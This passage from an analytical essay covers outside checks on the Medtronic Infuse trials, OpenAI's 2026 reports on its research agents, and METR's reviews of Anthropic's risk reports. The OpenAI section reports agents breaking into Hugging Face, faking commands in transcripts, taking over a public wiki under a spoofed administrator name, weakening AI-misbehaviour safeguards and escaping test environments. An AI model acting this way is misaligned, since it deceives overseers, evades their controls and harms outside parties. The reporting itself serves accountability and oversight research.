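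An outsider needs data on individual patients to check a trial's results. A registry's table of harms depends on how the sponsor coded each event, and coding can hide a harm, as it did in the Paxil trial. Medtronic agreed to release patient-level data in 2011, when doubts about one of its best-selling products had become hard to ignore.

### Why Medtronic turned to Yale

Infuse is a genetically engineered human protein, rhBMP-2, that makes bone grow. Surgeons soak a sponge in the protein and place the sponge between two bones of the spine so that they fuse. This spares the patient a second operation to take bone from the hip. The FDA approved Infuse in 2002 for one type of operation on the lower back, but doctors may use an approved product in other ways. The Star Tribune's *Medtronic's lost Infuse study, a question of risk* cites research finding that at least 85% of US operations with such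 proteins from 2003 to 2007 were for uses the FDA had not reviewed.

In June 2011 The Spine Journal devoted an issue to the early Medtronic-funded trials. It concluded that the risk of adverse events was perhaps 10 to 50 times as high as the trials had suggested. At the time, a Senate committee was demanding the company's data, and it later found that Medtronic had helped write and edit research by doctors who had received $210 million from the company.

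Medtronic announced its agreement with Yale that August. The work went as follows:

1. Medtronic gave Yale about $2.5 million to pay for everything. Medtronic (2011) promised to take no part in choosing the analysts, reviewing the evidence or deciding how to release the data.
2. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale professor and well-known critic of industry, led the project with a committee of outside advisers. They invited applications and chose teams from the University of York in Britain and Oregon Health & Science University.
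3. In December 2011 Yale passed Medtronic's data to both teams. They covered 17 trials with 2,091 patients, about half of whom had received rhBMP-2. Yale also supplied the trial protocols, Medtronic's internal reports and 1,229 adverse event reports that the FDA had received.
4. Each team wrote its own plan and did its own analysis, without any contact with the other.
5. The teams sent draft reports to Yale in August 2012. A Medtronic representative was among the reviewers who commented on them.
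6. The teams published their findings in the Annals of Internal Medicine in June 2013, and Yale then offered the data to other researchers.

Yale hired outside teams instead of doing the analysis itself because it wanted to put more distance between Medtronic and the analysts, and to find out whether a second group would reach the same answer. It kept the two teams apart because they might otherwise have settled on the same method and made the same mistake. No reviewer saw both drafts before publication.

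Questions about the data went through a Yale coordinator. *Yale-Medtronic Experience*, a presentation by Kuntz, Medtronic's chief scientist, says the company logged each question and answer. Its staff could explain how a trial had been run or what a data field meant, but could not discuss the review teams or their methods. Medtronic removed identifying details from the patients' records before sending them, and an outside statistician certified the process.

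### What the two teams found

Both teams compared rhBMP-2 with the older method, a graft of bone from the patient's hip. The table gives the risk ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, from York's own paper and from a later comparison by Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*:

| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Successful fusion at 24 months | 1.12 (1.02 to 1.23), all operations together | 1.05 (0.88 to 1.24), surgery from the front; 1.16 (0.96 to 1.41), surgery from the back |
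| Cancer at 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) |
| Cancer by 48 months | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 1.82 (0.84 to 3.95) |

York concluded that rhBMP-2 made fusion more likely and Oregon found no consistent difference, though their estimates were close. York combined all types of operation, which gave it more patients and a narrower confidence interval. Oregon kept the types separate because they carry different risks, so it had too few patients in each group to be sure of a small benefit. York also obtained data from a trial that Medtronic had not sponsored.

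Less pain matters more to patients than a better X-ray. York's paper, *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (Simmonds, Brown and colleagues, 2013), found that disability scores improved by only 3.5 points out of 100 more with the product than with a hip graft, which the York team judged too little to matter. Pain at or shortly after surgery was more common with the product. The Oregon team was more critical, finding no proven clinical advantage and possible important harms, and had trouble identifying any patients who clearly should receive the product.

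Neither team could settle whether rhBMP-2 causes cancer, because the cases were few and of many different types. Oregon's result at 24 months might have alarmed someone who read nothing else, and it did not appear in York's paper. A reader with both papers could tell which findings depended on an analyst's choices.

Medtronic had no control over these conclusions, but it could still choose what to emphasize. The headline of its *First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE® Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University* (2013) called Infuse an "important treatment option".

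### The journal articles compared with the data

The York researchers also used the data to check the earlier company-funded articles. *Reporting of industry funded study outcome data* (Rodgers, Brown and colleagues, 2013) compared the patient data, Medtronic's internal reports and what had appeared in journals or at conferences about the same trials. Results had appeared for only 11 of the 17 trials.

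The three accounts showed similar benefits but different harms. The published randomised trials had recorded 2,302 adverse events, and the articles reported 533 of them (23%). For trials of Infuse itself, the version on sale, they reported 122 of 1,108 (11%). Some articles listed only events that were "serious", "related" or "unanticipated", without defining those terms. Medtronic's internal reports included far more of the harms, so they were a much better guide to safety than the published articles available to surgeons.

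The Oregon team thought the articles had also misrepresented the benefits, partly by reporting the same results more than once. The two teams agreed that the articles had left out harms but disagreed about how much they had exaggerated the benefits.

Rodgers and colleagues found that analysing the patient data took no more work than piecing together results from dozens of articles. They suggested that if regulators or companies cannot release patient data, releasing even the internal reports would be a great improvement. Those reports would not reveal harms that the company had misclassified, but releasing them would stop it from leaving out nine-tenths of the harms.

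### How independent the analysis was

The agreement protected the analysts mainly because Medtronic gave up the important decisions in advance. The company could not look for a friendlier team after seeing a draft, and it could not veto publication. This seems to have worked, since two teams paid with Medtronic's money found little or no useful advantage in a product with estimated 2011 sales of $750 million.

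Low and colleagues, several of whom helped run the project, wrote that neither the teams nor their funders had a financial interest in the product. Yale, which paid the teams, had no such interest, but the money came from Medtronic. The important safeguard was that payment did not depend on what the teams found.

Other safeguards were weaker. Medtronic was among the reviewers, so it could correct mistakes but also press for softer wording. Both teams publicly registered their plans in February 2012, two months after the data arrived, but the plans left out the details of the analysis. A team could therefore have changed its methods after looking at the data. Using two teams reduces this worry, because neither knew which methods the other would use.

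Krumholz hoped that anyone who doubted the findings would repeat the analysis. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, report that only four groups asked for the data. Yale approved all four requests, and two of the groups published papers, both on narrower questions. Medtronic withdrew the data in the summer of 2015 because nobody had asked for them since January 2014. Open data are little use as a check unless someone has the time and money to analyze them, and the original project had paid two teams to do that.

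### The study that Yale's teams never saw

Re-analysts can work only with what the original researchers recorded. If a patient has trouble swallowing for a week after neck surgery but recovers before the first check-up, and nobody asks about it, re-analysis cannot find it because it was never in the data. The Oregon team judged that the Infuse trials had been poor at looking for harms. The trials also had little data on some uses of Infuse, so the team could combine results for only two of four types of spinal operation.

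The list of studies had a more avoidable gap. *In Praise of Good Corporate Behavior* (Brody, 2011) welcomed the agreement, but the health writer Shannon Brownlee objected in a comment that Medtronic still controlled which data it disclosed. Krumholz replied, "We have complete control." He was right about the analysis, but Medtronic's control over disclosure was the project's main weakness.

From 2006 to 2008, Medtronic collected the medical records of 3,647 Infuse patients at 26 hospitals and clinics, hoping to win approval for more uses. The records contained more than 1,000 adverse events, including four deaths, which the patients' doctors did not blame on Infuse. Medtronic ended the project in 2008, archived the data and did not report the events to the FDA, despite the 30-day deadline for device reports. The Star Tribune, which uncovered the story in 2016, reports that a Medtronic team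 found the data again in February 2013.

Both teams had almost finished by the time Medtronic told Krumholz about the records. Krumholz said he never saw the database and chose not to provide it to the teams because they were concentrating on conventional trials. Medtronic (2016) also argued that the records were outside the scope of Yale's work. Medtronic had promised Yale its trial data and the adverse event reports filed with the FDA. The records were neither, but they fell outside the second category only because Medtronic had not filed them. If Medtronic had reported the events on time, the teams would have received those reports with the 1,229 others, although they might still have left them out of their main calculations.

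Medtronic says that the events were of known types, that an independent doctor agreed, and that the FDA required no change to the product's label. The FDA let the company submit 1,039 of the events as a summary, then withheld even that number from the public as a trade secret until September 2015. Star Tribune's *Lost Medtronic data showed serious risks with Infuse surgical implant* (2018) describes the full list, which the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law. The list covered 1,923 complications, including 39 cases of serious difficulty swallowing after neck surgery. In July 2008, about two months after Medtronic archived the records, the FDA warned doctors about life-threatening swelling after such operations. The records could have strengthened that warning even if they revealed no new type of harm.

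According to Ortho Spine News' *Medtronic says failure to report Infuse data was unintentional* (2016), Medtronic told two senators that it had not meant to hide the study. It blamed unclear policies and said that its spine division had no master list of its clinical activities. If so, the company could not have given Yale a complete set of data even if it had wanted to. Compulsory registration would not have revealed the missing study either, because the 2007 law covers trials that assign a treatment, and Medtronic had only reviewed old records. To find the study, Yale's teams would have needed an inspector's power to search the company's archives, or a list on which Medtronic had to enter every study before anyone knew its results.

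## OpenAI's published figures on its own research automation

In 2026 OpenAI published two reports on how much of its own research AI agents now do. *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September, and a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed on 18 November. The figures show that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily and that agents finish more tasks without help than they did in the spring. They don't show how much this has sped up the research. OpenAI acknowledged this and published some unfavourable results, but it calculated the figures from internal logs that outsiders cannot see.

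| Measure | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Time agents spent running | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day |
| Median agent use per researcher, at list prices | More than $600 a day | $2,400 a day |
| Agent use at the 90th percentile, at list prices | More than $7,000 a day | $23,000 a day |
| Experiments per person running them | Highest since January 2025 | Almost level |
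| Unaided success on tasks of two to four hours | No figure in the text | 46%, up from 23% in March |
| Unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours | No figure in the text | 35%, up from 13% in March |

### Agent hours and computing bills

OpenAI calculated that, by mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, and that the total includes agents started by other agents.

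This figure measures how long the agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. Suppose a researcher sets four agents to hunt for the same bug, each runs for two hours, and one finds it. That adds eight hours, a full agent-workday, to the total, although a good engineer might have found the bug in half an hour. Running time is easy to mistake for output. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, told Fortune readers that the agents produced more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked.

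The true running time was probably higher than 3.1, because OpenAI tracks most but not all of its staff's use of agents. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Staff told OpenAI that agents are especially good at fixing infrastructure, so the engineers who maintain it could account for much of the growth, while the scientists who design new models delegate far less.

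By November the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If OpenAI calculated it the same way as the earlier figure of 3.1, running time per researcher had almost doubled.

The dollar figures grew faster. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that median daily use was 62% higher in October than in September and that use at the 90th percentile had more than doubled. OpenAI warned that these figures can rise because researchers switch to more expensive models or a new model uses more text to do the same job.

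The figures also value researchers' usage at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above what it costs OpenAI to run the models. The TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) has a summary line about researchers "burning up to $23,000 a day", but $23,000 is the 90th percentile, so about one researcher in ten used more than that.

### Experiments and other signs of progress

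The number of experiments is closer to what outsiders want to know, because researchers need experiments to find out whether an idea works. In September OpenAI reported that experiments per "active experimenter" had reached a record in August. It noted that its computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Also, if "active experimenters" excludes managers and engineers who run no experiments, the figure can't show whether the organisation as a whole is testing more ideas per person.

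Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noticed that experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off by November while spending on agents soared. Lines of code per contributor had grown about eightfold, but if agents had made research eight times faster, one would expect many more experiments. Perhaps researchers had run out of computing power or were running fewer but larger experiments, or much of the new code may have contributed little. The experiment count alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but it is a good reason not to treat code or agent hours as a measure of progress.

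A more direct measure would be how quickly OpenAI's models improve. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that this evidence always arrives late, because nobody can observe a gain until a model has it. AI's contribution is also hard to separate from those of human researchers and additional computing power.

Some of the most convincing evidence in the September report comes from numbers that nobody had been trying to improve and no AI graded. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. However, these numbers cover only troubleshooting.

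OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using a scheme from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Writing code was the largest category in January and kept growing, while high-level planning remained a tiny share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A decision to abandon a line of research may take a hundred words, while the code for a single experiment may take thousands. Agents could therefore influence planning more than its share of tokens suggests.

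### What 46% success means

The most informative figure in either report is the success rate. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that agents finished 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March.

The rate varied with the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Part of this gap may come from failures being easier to notice in serving code, which tends to crash or run slowly when it is bad. If an agent misses a subtle fault in a training run and no one else spots it, the session may look like a success.

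The gap also shows how the overall rate could rise without better agents. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work. If monitoring made up a tenth of the tasks, agents would succeed about 30% of the time. If researchers learned what agents are good at and raised monitoring to four-tenths, the same agents would succeed 47% of the time. OpenAI similarly warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

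Changes in what researchers delegate could also hide progress. OpenAI found in September that researchers were giving agents more complex work than before, which would lower the success rate even as agents improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same set of tasks from March.

OpenAI groups tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, and the September report does not explain how OpenAI makes these estimates. If they are too high, one-hour jobs end up in the group for two to four hours and make that group easier.

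### An AI system as the examiner

For the September report, OpenAI used what it called an "agentic classifier", an AI system that judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also left points off its graph if they represented fewer than 50 work sessions or 50 users. This cutoff avoids drawing conclusions from a handful of cases, but it may remove the longest and rarest tasks. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates can't be read as a single trend.

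Leaving out uncertain cases can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose agents attempt 300 tasks and the classifier cannot label 100 of them as successes or failures. If 92 of the other 200 succeeded, the reported success rate is 46%. Counting all 300 tasks, the rate would be 31% if every unlabeled task had failed and 64% if every one had succeeded. The unlabeled tasks seem more likely to have failed than succeeded, since researchers often abandon a session that is going badly without recording why. OpenAI did not disclose in its September report how many tasks it left out, so readers cannot calculate this range.

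The classifier may also overrate the models' work. On 17 November, the day before OpenAI's second report, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), for which it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. OpenAI's classifier is presumably built on one of its own models, in which case it is grading the output of closely related models.

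This finding doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's figures, because Epoch AI's models were judging the quality of research, while OpenAI's classifier often has firmer evidence, such as whether a program ran. The preference should matter most for analysis and writing, where the only evidence of success may be that the result looks good.

A constant bias would also affect the level of success more than the trend. If the classifier passed one failed task in five and never rejected a success, a reported 46% would mean a true rate of about 33%, and a reported 23% would mean about 4%. OpenAI would be overstating how often its agents succeed but slightly understating how much they had improved. The improvement could be an illusion only if the classifier had become more lenient or the agents had become better at making failed work look finished.

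The second possibility is realistic. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and one of its investigators, Ajeya Cotra, found that about 7% of the transcripts contained fake commands. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) quotes her explanation that the agent pretended to run one command while running another. These transcripts came from agents that were already cheating on a security test, so the rate in ordinary research is probably lower. But a classifier that relies on transcripts would have trouble with any agent that faked commands.

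The choice of how to count cheating can affect a result more than any other choice. In July, eWeek (2026) reported METR's estimates of how long a task one OpenAI model could handle. The estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, though the higher figure is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR published both. The same problem arises for OpenAI's classifier when an agent rewrites a scoring script and announces an improvement, and the September report does not explain how OpenAI would count that case.

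The simplest remedy is for people to grade a random sample of the same tasks and for OpenAI to publish how often their grades match the classifier's. OpenAI's description of its September methods includes no such comparison, though it acknowledges that success rates are difficult to validate. Outside review can find errors quickly when the work is public. In October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, and by the next day it had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. Outsiders don't have that kind of access to the research tasks behind the 46%.

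### The automated research intern

In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. It defined an intern as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. In the September report it said that it had met the goal "according to our measurements". Gear Live (2026) observed that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and judged the result.

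The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completes one three-day task in fifty "can" carry out such tasks, as can one that completes nearly all of them. The longest tasks whose results OpenAI discusses in the text of its September report would take a person four to eight hours, and people had intervened in more than half of the successful ones over the previous six months. By October, agents were finishing 35% of tasks of that length unaided. The rate for tasks of several days is presumably lower, but the definition allows human direction, so unaided success is a stricter test than the one OpenAI set itself.

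The goal may also have become easier. Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* draws on an earlier interview with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. A summary of the article describes the planned intern as able to work "independently" on tasks that take a few days. In the September definition, the intern works under human direction. This is weak evidence that OpenAI made the goal easier, because the earlier wording is not the company's own.

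Announcing a goal a year in advance is better than choosing one after seeing the results, but it protects against wishful grading only if the company also defines failure in advance. The Paxil trial's protocol included such a definition, so outsiders could later show that the drug had fallen short. Outsiders could not do the same for OpenAI's research intern goal. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which leaves it time to publish a test, a pass mark and the name of an outside examiner.

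### Candour and commercial interest

OpenAI deserves credit for stating many of these weaknesses itself. It wrote that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as its metrics, and called its measurements preliminary. It published the 25% success rate alongside the 79%. In interviews for the November report, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas from the development of its model GPT-6 Astra, and staff credited those ideas to people. But they said its coding agent, Codex, had helped produce important insights for the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

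OpenAI also published awkward evidence about its own safety restrictions. In August it found signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and restricted where staff could run it. In the following week, across the research workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%. This suggests that restricting one dangerous model may do little to slow the company's research as a whole. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this without OpenAI's help.

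Other figures are easier to use as advertising. OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, an essay on its business, cites the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays while arguing that better models make more work worth paying for. The November report included a survey in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and only 101 people answered it. Anthropic has also surveyed its staff about AI's usefulness, and such answers are hard to check at either company.

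OpenAI also reported that contributions to safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than in any other area it tracked. It called this a rough proxy for effort and said that some of the increase reflected new hires and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, so a company can report more safety work partly because its safety measures failed.

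METR has warned that reporting on AI's contributions to AI research is biased towards successes. OpenAI's reports are less one-sided than most, but the company decides which measures to publish and can drop one that becomes embarrassing. It gave no date for its next update. In September, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards AI that improves itself, and it renewed the proposal in November. Such a requirement would reduce the company's discretion over what it reports, and could use metrics suggested by Chan, Padarath and colleagues. If companies had to publish the same list of metrics on fixed dates, omissions would be obvious.

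### What OpenAI disclosed about its agents' misconduct

In its September report, OpenAI disclosed that it had interrupted its own training. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI said that other research continued. Its decision to volunteer this information suggests that it cared about more than looking fast and safe.

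But the break-in that led to the pause had a victim outside OpenAI, so the company could not have kept it entirely secret. OpenAI also let METR investigate, and METR took no payment. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and planned repairs, and the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, which made the company shut down the training service.

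OpenAI handled another incident differently. A group of its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to help one another with their tasks. On 26 May they began to make some edits under an administrator's name, with one letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The public learned of this only in early September. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known many months earlier, and Kahn reports that the company had failed to disclose it. If OpenAI knew by the end of May, it stayed silent for about three months.

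*OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that researchers made the incident public and that outsiders were still waiting for details from OpenAI when the September report appeared. That report discusses Hugging Face but does not mention the wiki. OpenAI might reasonably say that a report on research speed need not list incidents, but the difference between the two cases suggests that voluntary disclosure works best when someone else already knows. Anyone could find the agents' edits because the wiki was public, whereas misconduct confined to OpenAI's own network would leave no public record.

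Outsiders also can't measure the delay, because they have no record of when OpenAI learned about the wiki. A medical device report includes the equivalent date.

On 20 October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. In November, according to EconoTimes, California sued the company, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped from testing environments. Some of the alleged escapes may have been trivial, but the count far exceeds the two major incidents involving OpenAI's agents that Moody had listed in September.

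### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

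The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts may be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator could still send it something company policy forbids, and a company could enforce a real policy more strictly against people whose disclosures it dislikes. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised them to share. Neither account, as the Associated Press reported it, settles this.

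The dispute matters for OpenAI's figures because an evaluator such as METR depends on staff to tell it which logs exist and what a published number leaves out. The penalty case against Roche also put this openness at risk. In that case a company feared a regulator's fine, whereas OpenAI's remaining researchers may fear their own employer. If staff stop talking, drug inspectors can still demand the files, but METR had no legal power to demand them from OpenAI.

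## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's outside assessments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two reports in 2026 on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed the part of each report that deals with AI research automation. Between August and October, METR also spent eleven weeks studying how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. But Anthropic had a redaction right, the power to remove information from an outside assessor's published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

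### The staff survey in the February report

Anthropic had already let METR check some of its safety claims. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that two older Claude models were very unlikely to take harmful autonomous actions that would lead to a later catastrophe. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar argument about Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear. Both times, METR read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report.

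In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied on internal tests of research skills, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR published its review on 8 May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

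Much of METR's criticism concerned the survey. METR said that too few people had answered it and that the answer options were too coarse, and it objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to questions like these are hard to get.

The number of respondents matters. Suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job, and all ten say no. By the usual statistical standard, that result is still compatible with about a quarter of the company's researchers thinking it could.

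Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In the invented survey, replacing one of the ten answers with a blank would raise the figure only from 26% to 28%. The mistake is more worrying because it suggests that Anthropic had not checked its summary carefully. It also presumably helped the company's case, since a "no" would mean that the model could not do the work.

METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. AI could greatly speed up AI research, and so increase the danger, well before it did all of the work.

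METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it was not available when Anthropic decided to release the model.

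METR recommended a larger survey with finer answer options and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. In an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see. METR had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August. It was 186 pages long and covered February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low but was less sure of this than before, partly because its best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted the statement that Claude now wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into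 Anthropic's production software. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, credited the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* with disclosing a lot of new information it could have withheld, some of it alarming.

The public and private versions of the report differed on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped it up considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

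METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. An acceleration factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in an earlier reference period. The public statement's wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate, but readers could easily imagine a factor of 1.4 or 1.6. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

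Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. If its staff thought the central estimate was probably too high, "less than 2" was their best short answer. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to 2 and that the company thought it might have passed 2. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Outsiders had only that version for twelve weeks, until METR published its review on 5 November.

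### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

A factor of 2 has a special meaning under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document in which the company sets out how it will manage the dangers of more capable models. The policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, lists the two conditions in the version that took effect in July:

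- Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
- The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. In early November, Anthropic still said in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

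Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. She concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The policy's wording could support either answer. It covers progress Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so a company that expected its pace to double within weeks could be said to have met the first condition already. But the policy uses the fastest sustained past rate as its baseline, while METR compared current progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an unusually fast spell during those months, its current pace could be twice the average and still be less than twice the fastest rate.

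### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR published a second, longer document on 5 November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR did the work. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free model tokens, most of which it used to analyse the data.

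METR called its access "unprecedented". *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included measurements from both main stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

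This access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded. An assessor in that position can check the company's calculations but may miss a mistake in how the company ran its tests.

Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the public has no outside figure for the share of computing power Anthropic devotes to safety.

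### How the capability index works

METR's main published measurement uses a score that combines the results of many benchmarks. A single benchmark is a poor guide to progress over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones get nearly every question right. Epoch AI designed the Epoch Capabilities Index to avoid this problem, and Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR calls the AECI.

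The method comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who have sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*. In the standard form, the predicted score is:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *a* describes how steeply scores on the benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If *a* is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the scores. A model's results on only some of the benchmarks are enough to estimate its capability.

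Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method. It also draws on Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets of scores overlap too little to compare Anthropic's index directly with the public one. To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date. The acceleration factor is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. In METR's graph, the later line rises about 29 points a year, so a factor of 1.9 implies that the earlier line rose about 15.

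Easy tests make the index less reliable. Under the formula, raising a score from 97% to 98% requires about ten times as large an increase in capability as raising it from 50% to 51%. Once a model answers almost everything correctly, a few lucky answers or ambiguous questions can noticeably change its estimated capability. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly close to this point.

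### Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9

METR's estimates vary a great deal with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, including evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2; METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
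| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

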